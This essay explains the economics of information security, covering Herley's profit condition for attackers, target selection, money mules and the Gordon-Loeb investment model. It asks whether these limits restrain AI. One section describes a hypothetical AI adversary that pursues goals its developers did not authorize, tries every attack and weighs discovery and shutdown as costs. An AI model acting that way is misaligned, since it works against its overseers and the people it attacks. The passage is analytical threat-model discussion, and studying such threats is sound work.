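# The economics of information security and whether its limits on attackers apply to AI

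## The question and the ideas it rests on

The economics of information security is the study of how costs, gains and incentives affect the safety of computer systems. Researchers ask who pays when a system fails, what an attacker earns by breaking in, and how much protection is worth buying. Their answers bear on whether people can rely on imperfect safeguards against an AI system that works against them, as they already do against criminals.

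Most people neglect some basic precautions, and one of the field's central puzzles is why few of them come to serious harm in any given year.

Many people neglect basic security precautions. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, in *Cybercrime Victimization Climbs to Record High 44% Over Five-Year Period* (2026), reported that 31% of the adults it surveyed in 2025 always installed software updates, down from 44% in 2021, and that 22% consistently backed up their data. Ignorance explains only part of this. In *Oh, Behave!* (2026), a survey by CybSafe, which sells security software, 21% of respondents knew how to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) but had never used it or had stopped. Other precautions are more common. The Office for National Statistics reported in its March 2026 bulletin on fraud and computer misuse that 82% of people in England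 and Wales lock their phones or tablets with a password or passcode.

In *Crime in England and Wales* (October 2026), the Office for National Statistics estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, meaning hacking and viruses, in the year to June 2026. That is about 1.7 for every 100 people aged 16 and over. Fraud is far more common, at 4.5 million incidents or roughly nine per 100 people, but that includes bogus callers and other scams that need no computer. Most fraud losses are small. In the year to March 2025, 70% of frauds with a loss cost the victim less than £250, and 11% cost £1,000 or more. On those figures, there was about one loss of £1,000 or more for every 150 adults. Banks and others refunded the victim in full in 70% of all frauds with a loss.

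Some evidence suggests that harm from cybercrime is common. In the National Cybersecurity Alliance's survey, 44% of respondents reported having lost money or data to cybercrime, but the announcement gives no period for that figure. If it is a lifetime total, the yearly rate could still be low. Surveys of victims also miss intrusions that the victims never noticed. Businesses fare worse than individuals. In a British government survey, 19% of businesses had suffered at least one cybercrime in the past year. The puzzle is therefore strongest for serious, noticed harm to ordinary people.

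In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" This is a puzzle because nearly everyone has a weak point, and by an old rule of thumb, a system is only as safe as its weakest point.

### One defender and one attacker

Security engineers traditionally use a worst-case threat model, which assumes that an attacker will try every possible attack on a target until one works. In the standard example, Alice has something to protect and Mallory wants to get at it. Alice is safe only if she blocks every attack Mallory could try. If she misses one, Mallory gets in, and she is no better off than if she had blocked none.

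The assumption of an all-powerful opponent made sense when researchers first adopted it. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the early Internet had only academics on it and therefore no attacks to study. Researchers had to reason about everything that could conceivably go wrong, so they imagined an opponent able to intercept and alter any message. Criminals came online after the dotcom boom, and researchers could then study what real attackers did. They also had a practical reason to do so, since defending every system against an all-powerful opponent costs too much.

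In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Herley argues against applying the worst-case model to everybody. Some of his objections are logical. If anything short of complete defence is worthless, then so is almost every individual security measure, because almost none completes the defence. Nobody can say that software that records keystrokes is a bigger danger than a stranger looking over one's shoulder, because under the model Alice has to stop both. She can also never finish, because the list of attacks keeps growing and includes some she has never heard of.

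Herley's other objection is that there are too few attackers for most users to have a Mallory of their own who tries one attack after another. He took the number of Internet users as two billion. If there were two million attackers, about a third as many as there are software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The two million is an assumption, but even with ten times as many attackers there would be a hundred users for each.

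The count shows only that the worst-case model cannot fit everyone. Herley accepts that it does fit some people and organisations, those facing an attacker who will not give up. The count also assumes that attackers are people with limited working hours, which may not hold if the attacker is software.

Herley concedes that hardly anyone holds the worst-case view strictly. A standard textbook tempers it with the advice to protect things to a degree consistent with their value. He finds this too vague to use, because a defender can't tell from it which attacks to ignore. Deciding that requires knowing something about the attacker's costs and rewards, and about who bears the loss.

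### Who pays and who gains

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought the economic view of security to wide notice in 2001 with *Why Information Security is Hard*. He argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical weaknesses, whereas the common view was that better cryptography, firewalls and access controls would solve the problem. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money where it helped. Anderson's general lesson was to expect trouble wherever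 the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when protection fails.

Anderson took a second example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000 attackers took control of large numbers of ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might gladly spend $100 on software to protect that machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The owner isn't making a mistake, because the $1 would protect somebody else. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people. Externalities can lead to underinvestment, which means people spend less on security than would be best for society, even if they spend the amount that is best for themselves.

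By Anderson's account, about 17 people heard him present his paper at the conference that published it, though he had already given the talk to a larger audience that autumn. He and Varian then organised the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) in 2002, which brought together scattered work on privacy, sharing information about software flaws and how much a firm should invest in protection. Anderson and Moore later wrote in their survey of the field, *The Economics of Information Security*, that incentives were becoming as important to the dependability of systems as technical design. The workshop still meets every year, and its *Call for Papers* for June 2026 invited research on topics including ransomware, underground markets and cyber-insurance.

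The change of approach can be seen in a 2005 debate at the workshop about why insurers were not selling billions of dollars of cover against online attack, as optimists had predicted a few years before. The possible explanations were that one virus could hit too many customers at once for the insurance to be profitable, that blame was too hard to assign, or that the security industry had overstated the risk. An engineer's list of possible attacks would not have settled the question, which depended on how often attacks happened and how much they cost.

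### Attackers who need a profit

The same reasoning applies to the attacker. A thief who wants money has to choose a victim, break in, and then turn the access into cash, a step known as monetization. All of this costs something. Herley's starting point is a condition that any such thief must meet in the long run:

E{G} − C > 0

In this profit condition, E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the average cost. The average gain takes failed attacks into account, and the cost includes finding victims and turning whatever the attacker obtains into money. Suppose an attack costs £10 to carry out and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, bringing in £500. The average gain is £5, so the attacker loses an average of £5 per attempt. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Knowing the name will occasionally open an account,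 but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

A target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and yield more than the attack costs. The density of viable targets is the share of the population that is viable. Attackers cannot tell from the outside which targets are viable, and Herley bases much of his detailed argument on the cost of finding out.

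How an attack's cost grows with the number of victims matters as much as the cost itself. The total cost of a scalable attack rises much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Mass phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails to millions of addresses, is the familiar example. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of people attacked, because each victim takes separate effort. Examples include a fraudulent email written for one person after research into their job and colleagues, and any attack that requires standing near the victim's screen. Some attacks start as scalable and become non-scalable. The scam in which a supposed Nigerian prince offers a fortune begins as bulk email and turns into slow individual manipulation once somebody replies.

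In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that non-scalable attacks reach far fewer people, so they have to bring in more money from each. An attacker who uses them does best to ignore anyone of average wealth or below, so most people never encounter most kinds of attack.

*The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a survey of the literature, lists curiosity, revenge, ideology and espionage as attackers' motives alongside money, and separates indiscriminate attacks from attacks on chosen victims. For the argument about AI, the important difference between attackers is what they do after a failure. An opportunistic attacker takes whichever victims are easiest to exploit, so a modest obstacle is often enough to send him elsewhere. A persistent attacker wants one particular target and keeps trying. This series of attempts is a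 campaign, which ends when the attacker either succeeds or is detected and removed.

An attacker who obeys the profit condition is "rationally bounded" in the sense that a calculation of gain and cost limits what he does. The phrase is easily confused with "bounded rationality", a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s to describe limits on the ability to calculate. People lack the information, time and mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Herley's thief may calculate perfectly well and still leave a victim alone, because the attack would cost him more than he would gain. Greater intelligence would loosen Simon's limits directly, but it loosens the profit condition only so far as it makes attacks cheaper or more rewarding. Otherwise, it only helps the thief see sooner which attacks are not worth making.

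### The dispute about AI

People who argue about the safety of advanced AI can draw opposite lessons from this. One is that security practice shows systems can be trusted without closing every route to failure. Banks and hospitals run on flawed software and their staff click on things they should not, yet the damage mostly stays within what society can bear. On this view, someone who refuses to rely on an AI system until its safeguards cover every conceivable failure is applying the worst-case threat model where it does not belong.

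The opposing view is that incomplete defences work only because the usual attacker wants money and moves on to easier targets. An attacker who didn't need a profit and wouldn't move on would be Mallory, who tries everything. An AI system with one objective and no reason to stop might be such an attacker. The two sides can agree about nearly all the facts of cybercrime but differ over whether the conditions that restrain criminals would also restrain an AI.

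The answer depends on the type of AI-related threat. An AI-assisted criminal is a human attacker who uses AI to lower costs and still wants money. Abrardi and colleagues report that AI lowers the barriers to entry for attackers, while its effect on the number and severity of attacks is still debated. However large that effect is, the profit condition still applies to these criminals. When C falls, some attacks that used to lose money become profitable, but the rest still lose money.

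An AI adversary is an AI system that itself pursues a goal its developers or operators did not authorize. It might need money, for instance to rent computers, and to that extent it would face the same difficulties as a thief. But its goal need not be money. Herley regards monetization as much harder than it looks, but notes that many attacks with other motives don't require it, since an intruder who wants a file or control of a server succeeds by getting it.

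Herley also says that the limit disappears if attacks cost nothing or the gain is unlimited. The profit condition then rules out no attack, and the worst-case model applies again in full. He argues that neither is true of criminals. If attacks were free, spam would long ago have crowded out all other traffic. Both points are open for an AI adversary. Its attempts might use up computing time or expose it to discovery and shutdown, which would be costs even if it spent no money. Herley did not try to settle whether an AI would weigh such costs, or whether it might want something so much that no cost could deter it. He confined his argument to attackers who want money, and left it to later research to find out which targets are most at risk from other attackers.

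## The case that attackers are limited by profit

Security researchers have mostly studied how attackers break in. Between 2010 and 2014 Herley, often writing with his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio, argued that how attackers choose victims and cash out matters just as much. Many attacks that work on a test machine never happen in practice because nobody can make them profitable.

### What the profit condition counts

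The profit condition, E{G} − C > 0, rules out more attacks than it seems to, because it includes failed attacks, the search for victims and the work of cashing out. A thief who looks only at his successes, or only at the price of his software, can think he is making a profit when he is losing money.

The simplest case is an attacker who attacks everybody. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley supposes that each viable target brings a net gain of G and that each attack on anyone else loses C. If d is the density of viable targets, an attack on N people brings in

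(d·G − (1 − d)·C)·N

which is positive only if d is greater than C/(G + C). This is the profit condition again, with the cost of the successful attacks already taken out of G. If one person in 100 is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If one in 10,000 is viable, it has to bring in more than 9,999 times as much.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". People often treat the cost of cybercrime as too small to matter, since a script can find victims while its owner sleeps, but Herley replies that somebody had to write the script and pay for the machines it runs on. He adds that finding a few dozen victims today is no reason to expect a few dozen more each day after. The script also delivers only access, and the hard work of getting money is still to come.

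### Cheap attacks on everyone and costly attacks on a few

How much the need for profit limits attackers depends on whether an attack is scalable. Few kinds are, because if even one step needs a person's attention for each victim, the cost rises in proportion to the number attacked. Scalable attacks also have a drawback for the criminal, since nobody can send millions of messages unnoticed. A successful campaign therefore alerts defenders and attracts imitators.

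In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley compares a mass attacker with a targeted attacker who has the same budget. Each one's takings are N·Y·V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the share who fall for the attack) and V is the average sum extracted from each victim. With s for scalable and n for non-scalable, the targeted attacker keeps up only if

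Nₙ·Yₙ·Vₙ ≥ Nₛ·Yₛ·Vₛ

A spammer can reach far more people than an attacker who spends time on each victim. Researchers documented one spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. Suppose it also cost $2,800 to run, and value an attacker's time at the American minimum wage. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim reaches 386 people, and the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

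A higher yield partly makes up for a targeted attacker's smaller reach. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for one that used personal information. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for all of the lost reach. But real spam does much worse than 16%. One pharmaceutical spam campaign made a sale for roughly every twelve million messages. Herley admits that a skilled targeted attacker might catch up when mass attacks yield so little.

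His stronger argument is that mass attackers produce so many hijacked computers and stolen passwords that the price of each falls. A spammer can respond by sending more, but a targeted attacker can't scale up in the same way because each attack still takes him as much work. If he keeps going after the same goods, he earns less every year, so he has to find victims from whom he can extract much more than the average.

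"Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," Herley said at a 2010 workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). To select targets, an attacker needs value to be concentrated in a few hands and visible from outside. If everyone had the same amount to steal, nobody would be worth singling out. If a few people had far more but showed no sign of it, the attacker would have to choose at random.

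Wealth and fame are both concentrated in a few people, which helps the targeted attacker. This concentration also protects nearly everyone else, because when a few people hold most of the value, most people have less than the average. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. That figure looks too low, but the argument holds as long as the share is small. An attacker who spends effort on anyone outside that minority lowers his average return.

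Even so, wealth is an imperfect guide to which targets are viable. The world's richest people are well known, but a rich person is worth attacking only if the attacker can get the money out.

The same arithmetic applies when mass attackers try to make their messages more personal. The spam campaign earned $0.000008 per email. If personal details had multiplied that by four and a half, adding them would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than $0.000028 per email, or about three thousandths of a cent. No one works for that little, so any personalization had to be fully automatic.

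### Why a mass attacker meets the average defence

So most people encounter only mass attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley explain why many of these attacks also fail, even against people with an obvious weak point.

Consider an attacker who wants one particular person. He looks through all the attacks he knows and picks the one with the best chance of success for its cost. That attack strikes the person's weakest point, and against such an attacker, Florêncio and Herley agree, she can't afford to neglect any defence. A mass attacker does something different. He picks one attack and uses it on everybody. Leaving out some of the paper's notation, his profit is

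(1 − s)·(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N·G_N) − C(N)

where pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for this attack, Gᵢ is what that person would yield, and s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway. The sum runs over everyone he attacks. Each person's precautions against this one attack reduce it a little, so what he faces is the combined effort of the whole crowd. A few people with no protection at all make no difference to him if the total stays below C(N).

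An attacker who targets people in bulk can't attack only the unprotected, because he doesn't know who they are. He also can't look for each person's weak point individually, because his cost per person is low only in bulk. He might reach 350 million people for $100, but nobody will sell him a way to reach 3.5 million for $1.

The dog's-name password shows how little an attack can earn when it depends on several unlikely conditions. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these rates gives one open account per million people attacked. If that account holds $100, the attacker earns a hundredth of a cent per person attacked.

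The attacker also has competition, because the attack is simple and always works on the same accounts. If 100 attackers try it, each can expect $1 from a million people, and out of that each has to pay for finding the names of a million people's dogs.

The three percentages are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three habits are unrelated. People who post their dog's name publicly may well be more likely to use it as a password. That would raise the yield, but it would have to rise a great deal to make the attack profitable.

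Florêncio and Herley make the same calculation for people who use one password everywhere. A thief with a thousand stolen Facebook passwords can get into an owner's bank account only if the owner uses the same password there and the thief's program can work out the bank and the username. If 1% of the owners reuse the password at a bank, and the program succeeds for 1% of those, he has about one chance in ten of getting into a single account. These percentages are again made up for illustration, and only attack data can show how close they are to the real ones.

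One consequence is that careless people benefit from other people's care. If everyone but one user chose strong passwords, guessing passwords would stop being profitable, and the one who kept "abcdefg" would be safer without having done anything. A whole population can also be careless without making attacks profitable, as long as people are careless in different ways. One person uses a dog's name, another a football team, another a wedding date, and none of these habits is common enough to be worth attacking.

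Attackers can also pass up an attack because an easier one is just as profitable. In 2010 researchers at Cambridge showed how to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use this method, since European shops also accepted American cards, which had no such protection.

The factor (1 − s) applies to every victim and every kind of attack. A bank may look for transfers to strangers, logins from unusual places and activity on accounts that rarely send money, and the thief has to get past all of these checks. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may do more good by improving fraud detection than by helping customers protect their passwords.

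### Finding the viable few

An attacker whose costs rise with every victim can't attack everyone, so he has to guess which targets would be profitable. Herley treats this as a problem of diagnosis. The attacker looks for signs that are common among profitable targets and rare among everyone else, much as a doctor looks for signs that distinguish the sick from the healthy.

Suppose some sign, such as a job title or a postcode, appears in a share t of viable targets and a share f of other people. If the attacker goes after everyone who shows it, he has d·t·N successes and (1 − d)·f·N failures. To stay in business he needs successes to make up at least a share T of his attacks:

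d·t / (d·t + (1 − d)·f) ≥ T

Rearranging gives

t/f ≥ [T/(1 − T)] · [(1 − d)/d]

When T and d are both small, the right-hand side is close to T/d, so the sign has to be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else.

If an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts and one person in 10,000 is viable, T/d is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000), or 500 (526 without the approximation). A population of a million has 100 viable targets. Even if all of them show the sign, the attacker can have at most 1,900 failures, so at most 1,900 of the other 999,900 people can show it.

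Few tests in any field are that good. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives two medical comparisons. A positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and the ratio is about 7.8 for the diagnosis that leads to an appendectomy. Doctors achieved those ratios after decades of work with very large numbers of known cases.

One of Herley's figures needs correcting. He writes that if certain signs give a 90% chance of finding a viable target when the density of such targets, d, is 0.01, the same signs give only a 0.09% chance when d is 0.00001. He divided 90% by 1,000 because the density is 1,000 times lower, but the chance falls in proportion to density only while it is small, so he can't scale down from 90% this way.

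Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact answer. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 in favour. At a density of 0.01, the odds before seeing the signs are 1 to 99, so the signs must be 9 × 99 = 891 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. At a density of 0.00001, the same signs give a chance of about 0.88%, or one in 113. Herley overstated the drop tenfold, but his conclusion still holds, because an attacker who needs one success in 20 would lose money with 112 failures for every success.

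Signs that someone is a viable target usually vary in strength, so an attacker can score everyone by how promising they look and attack those above a cut-off. A low cut-off catches most of the viable targets (true positives) but wastes effort on many people who yield nothing (false positives). A high cut-off saves that effort but misses most of the viable targets.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the attacker's trade-off, with the share of viable targets attacked on the vertical axis and the share of other people attacked on the horizontal. It starts at the bottom left, where he attacks nobody, and ends at the top right, where he attacks everybody. It rises steeply at first, because he begins with his best prospects, and then flattens. The T/d rule appears as a straight line from the bottom left with a slope of T/d. Only the part of the curve above that line gives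 him the success rate he needs.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley uses the curve to find the most profitable cut-off. Lowering the cut-off slightly brings in a few more viable targets and some more duds. The attacker should stop when the extra gain just equals the extra loss, which happens where the slope of the curve equals

[(1 − d)/d] · (C/G)

As d falls, this slope rises and the attacker moves towards the bottom left, where he attacks very few people. Herley gives an example in which a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker's score ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. When one person in 10 is viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 82% of viable targets. When one in 100 is viable, he profits most by attacking 34% of them. A tenfold fall in density therefore cuts the number of victims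 24-fold, even though the attacker is as skilled as before and each success pays the same.

The table gives the same paper's results for a better-informed attacker, whose score ranks the pair correctly 95% of the time and whose gain from a success is 20 times the cost of a failure. The numbers per million people are calculated from Herley's percentages.

| Density of viable targets | Viable targets per million people | Share of them he should attack | Victims per million people |
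|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

These figures assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. A different shape would change the figures, but fewer viable targets would still mean a steeper slope and a smaller share of those targets attacked.

Herley uses this to show that almost everyone in a population could escape harm even if everyone were vulnerable. In his example, there are 10,000 weaknesses, each of which makes one person in 10,000 a viable target, so everybody has exactly one. An attacker with the 90% score who exploits each weakness at the most profitable cut-off would still reach fewer than 1% of people. This result assumes that he searches the whole population for one weakness at a time. If he could afford to try all 10,000 on the same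 person, he would always get in.

Real attackers are more constrained than the model suggests, because they can run out of money before an attack succeeds. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds on average. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has spent $20,000, and there is a 37% chance that he has found no victims. If he started with $10,000, he is more likely than not to run out before his first success. He also can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has misjudged whether the attack is profitable. A cautious attacker therefore requires a high success rate, even for an attack that would pay well in the long run, and so passes over additional viable targets.

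Attackers can easily misjudge how profitable an attack will be. Herley describes an attacker who thinks viable targets are ten times as common as they are, expects each success to pay five times what it does, and believes his score is right 99% of the time when it is right 90% of the time. His takings are nearly 7,000 times smaller than he expected.

An attacker could learn from experience to score potential targets more accurately, but he needs victims to learn from. Herley suggests that a very accurate score might require hundreds of known viable targets, and where viable targets are rare, an attacker can't find that many without an accurate score. Attackers also have reason not to pool their cases as doctors do, since a rival who learns where the victims are will take a share.

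One solution is to get victims to identify themselves, as the "Nigerian" scam does. On a website that collects these scam emails, 51% of the emails claimed to come from Nigeria and another 34% from elsewhere in West Africa. This seems foolish, because the scam is so notorious that mentioning Nigeria puts most readers on their guard.

Herley's explanation is that the scammer wants most readers to be suspicious. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then becomes suspicious is a false positive who has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd story drives such people away at the start, and those who reply are more likely to pay. A more plausible email would bring more replies and also more victims, but less profit.

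The model supports this explanation, but Herley didn't test it. The count of emails shows only that scammers commonly use this wording, not why they chose it or whether a different story would earn them less.

### Access is not money

An attacker who has a victim's bank password still has to get the money out, and banks can reverse most transfers once somebody reports a fraud. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley point out that an American rule, Regulation E, guarantees that consumers get back money stolen with their bank password. The customer can later disown a transfer that needed only a password, so to get a payment that nobody can reverse, the attacker needs someone who really does authorize it.

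That person is the money mule, an accomplice who often doesn't know that he is helping a thief. The thief transfers money from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule withdraws it and sends it on through a service such as Western Union, whose transfers nobody can reverse. When the victim complains, her bank takes back the first transfer, which leaves the mule short by the amount he sent on. Florêncio and Herley observe in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the thief therefore ends up with the mule's money.

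Thieves can use a mule for only one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce, so they constantly need new mules. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the shortage of mules, not the supply of passwords, limits this kind of fraud. If thieves steal twice as many passwords but recruit no more mules, they make no more money, and passwords become cheaper. This would explain the anecdotal reports, from 2007 onwards, that criminals were selling stolen bank credentials for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account. In a talk called *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, Herley described credential theft as "a terrible business opportunity".

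*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) surveyed other sources of criminal income, which looked no more lucrative. Research from 2011 found that a market for infected computers paid $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Estimates from around the same time put all spammers' combined yearly revenue at tens of millions of dollars. Fake antivirus software brought in about $97 million worldwide. The "stuck in London" scam, in which the thief takes over an account and asks the owner's friends for emergency cash, brought in about $10 million.

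These sums are more than a decade old, and this part of the argument is more dated than the rest. The bottleneck Herley describes comes from having to move money out of an account whose owner will object. In a ransomware attack, the criminal locks the victim's files and demands payment to release them, so the victim sends the money herself. Herley gave ransomware one sentence in 2014, saying that it worked best on people without good backups. The profit condition still applies to ransomware, but a criminal who can make his victims pay him directly doesn't need stolen passwords or mules to drain their accounts.

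### Which attacks the argument says to neglect

Herley wanted to give defenders a reasoned way to decide which precautions to skip. Everyone still needs some protection against scalable attacks, because those attacks reach everyone. Fortunately, there are only a few kinds, and they are easy to notice.

Defenders can save effort on non-scalable attacks. Herley thinks the best ones to neglect are those where nothing distinguishes the viable targets, those where viable targets are very rare, and those that yield things a thief can hardly sell. His example is spying on a screen or keyboard from close by. He guesses that perhaps one screen or keyboard in 100,000 would be worth the effort, and nobody knows how to tell which one. An attacker who needs to succeed once in 20 attempts would have to find signs that are 5,000 times as common among viable targets as among all screens and keyboards. Ordinary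 email and social-media accounts are worth little to a thief on average, though a few lead to something valuable.

Herley acknowledges that nobody can measure density or visibility exactly, so some of these judgements will be wrong, and defenders will discover the mistakes only after the losses begin. He says that clear evidence that criminals are making money from some type of victim or attack should override the model, and he named small American businesses and personalized phishing as cases that already called for more protection. Defenders can also recognise any group of profitable victims that attackers can, and the members of such a group need to spend more than everyone else.

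Under this model, defenders can also reduce theft without closing holes. A bank could create phantom accounts that look real but contain nothing, so that thieves waste effort on them. Adding false targets lowers the density of viable ones, and when density is already low, the number of victims falls much faster than density. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. Engineers can also make a scalable attack non-scalable. Some operating systems already arrange a program's memory differently on each machine, so an attack that works on one computer needs fresh effort on the next.

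This argument concerns attackers who want money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank, but Herley thinks they would probably have got no money from it. The difficulty of making money from an attack did not protect Honan, because his attackers did their damage without earning anything.

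*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* explicitly excludes from its model attacks motivated by revenge, jealousy, curiosity or the wish for fame, as well as the long campaigns against chosen organisations that security specialists call advanced persistent threats. The model also doesn't cover attackers who target only one person, or who value what the victim has at more than it would sell for.

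## The case that firms have good reasons to leave defences incomplete

A firm that keeps adding protection eventually reaches a point where the next dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of loss. If it cares only about its own profit, it will stop there, even though attackers still have some ways in. Economists have worked out where that point lies under various assumptions. Stopping there often isn't good for the firm's customers or for other firms.

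### How much protection is worth buying

Many researchers regard the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) as the first economic account of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. Gordon and Loeb concluded that many firms seemed to be spending too little. They cited a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach in the past year, and those who gave a figure for their losses reported an average of over $2 million.

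In the model, a firm has some information to protect, such as a customer list. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security. L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks in the first place, so a breach costing $2 million with an even chance of an attack gives an L of $1 million. Without new spending, the firm's expected loss is v·L. If it spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to minimise

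S(z, v)·L + z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk of a breach, that each reduces it by less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. A firm should therefore stop spending when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

How much it should spend depends on how quickly S falls, which the model leaves open. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas. Simple versions of them, with the constant 100,000 chosen for illustration, are

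- the fraction formula, S = v/(1 + z/100,000)
- the exponent formula, S = v^(1 + z/100,000)

Take L = $1,000,000 and v = 0.5, so that the expected loss is $500,000. Under the fraction formula, the last dollar saves exactly a dollar when

(1 + z/100,000)² = v·L/100,000 = 5

The square root of 5 is about 2.236, so the best z is about $124,000. The chance that an attack succeeds falls to 0.5/2.236, or about 22%. The firm's expected cost, including remaining losses and spending, drops from $500,000 to about $347,000. It could cut the risk to about 15% by spending another $100,000, but that would save only $69,000 in expected losses.

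The table repeats the calculation for both formulas and for more vulnerable information, with L still at $1,000,000.

| Chance of success before spending (v) | Formula | Best spending | Chance of success afterwards | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fraction | $124,000 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.5 | Exponent | $179,000 | 14% | 36% |
| 0.8 | Fraction | $183,000 | 28% | 23% |
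| 0.8 | Exponent | $260,000 | 45% | 32% |
| 0.9 | Fraction | $200,000 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.9 | Exponent | $0 | 90% | 0% |

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of formulas, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. In most cases it is well below that.

The exponent formula shows where the ceiling comes from. Let w be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending prevents. The best amount to spend, as a share of expected loss, is then ln(w)/w, where ln is the natural logarithm. If w is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. If w is very large, protection works so well that a small sum removes most of the risk. The share peaks at 1/e, when w equals e. In the example with v = 0.5, w is about 3.5, so the share is close to its maximum.

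The 37% figure is a share of the expected loss, not of the value of the information. It can also apply only to new spending, beyond the firewalls and staff a firm already has, so a firm can't check its whole security budget against 37% without knowing what its losses would be with no security at all.

Gordon and Loeb also restrict their model to losses below some large limit. They assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, and this assumption becomes unrealistic for a catastrophe. They say they don't intend the model to cover national or public assets either. Justifying incomplete safeguards against a catastrophic AI failure therefore requires a different argument.

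### Why 37% is not a general limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every formula that met their conditions. In 2006 two researchers found that it didn't.

Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, changed the assumption that each dollar helps less than the one before. In some of his formulas, returns rise at first and fall later. That could describe a defence that does little until it is nearly finished, such as a password rule that has to cover most of a firm's servers before it helps much. A firm considering such a defence may do best to spend either nothing or a lot. Hausken found four patterns of best spending, and in some of his cases the best amount exceeded the 37% ceiling.

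Hausken's cases depart from the original conditions, so they don't settle what happens when those conditions hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a counterexample that keeps them. He started with a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount b:

S = v·(1 − z/b)^k, for z below b

k controls how quickly returns diminish. With an expected loss of $500,000, k = 3 and b = $667,000, the firm should spend about $222,000, or 44% of its expected loss. As k falls towards 2, the highest possible share rises towards 50%. This formula lets S reach zero, which Gordon and Loeb don't allow, but Willemson showed that a small change to the end of the curve fixes this without changing how much the firm should spend.

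He then dropped a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, which allows k to fall towards 1. Each dollar then reduces the risk by almost the same amount, so a firm that finds the first dollar worth spending has reason to keep spending until it has removed nearly all of the risk. The highest share of the expected loss worth spending therefore approaches 100%. Similarly, a $490,000 repair that eliminates a $500,000 expected loss is worth buying, although it costs 98% of that loss.

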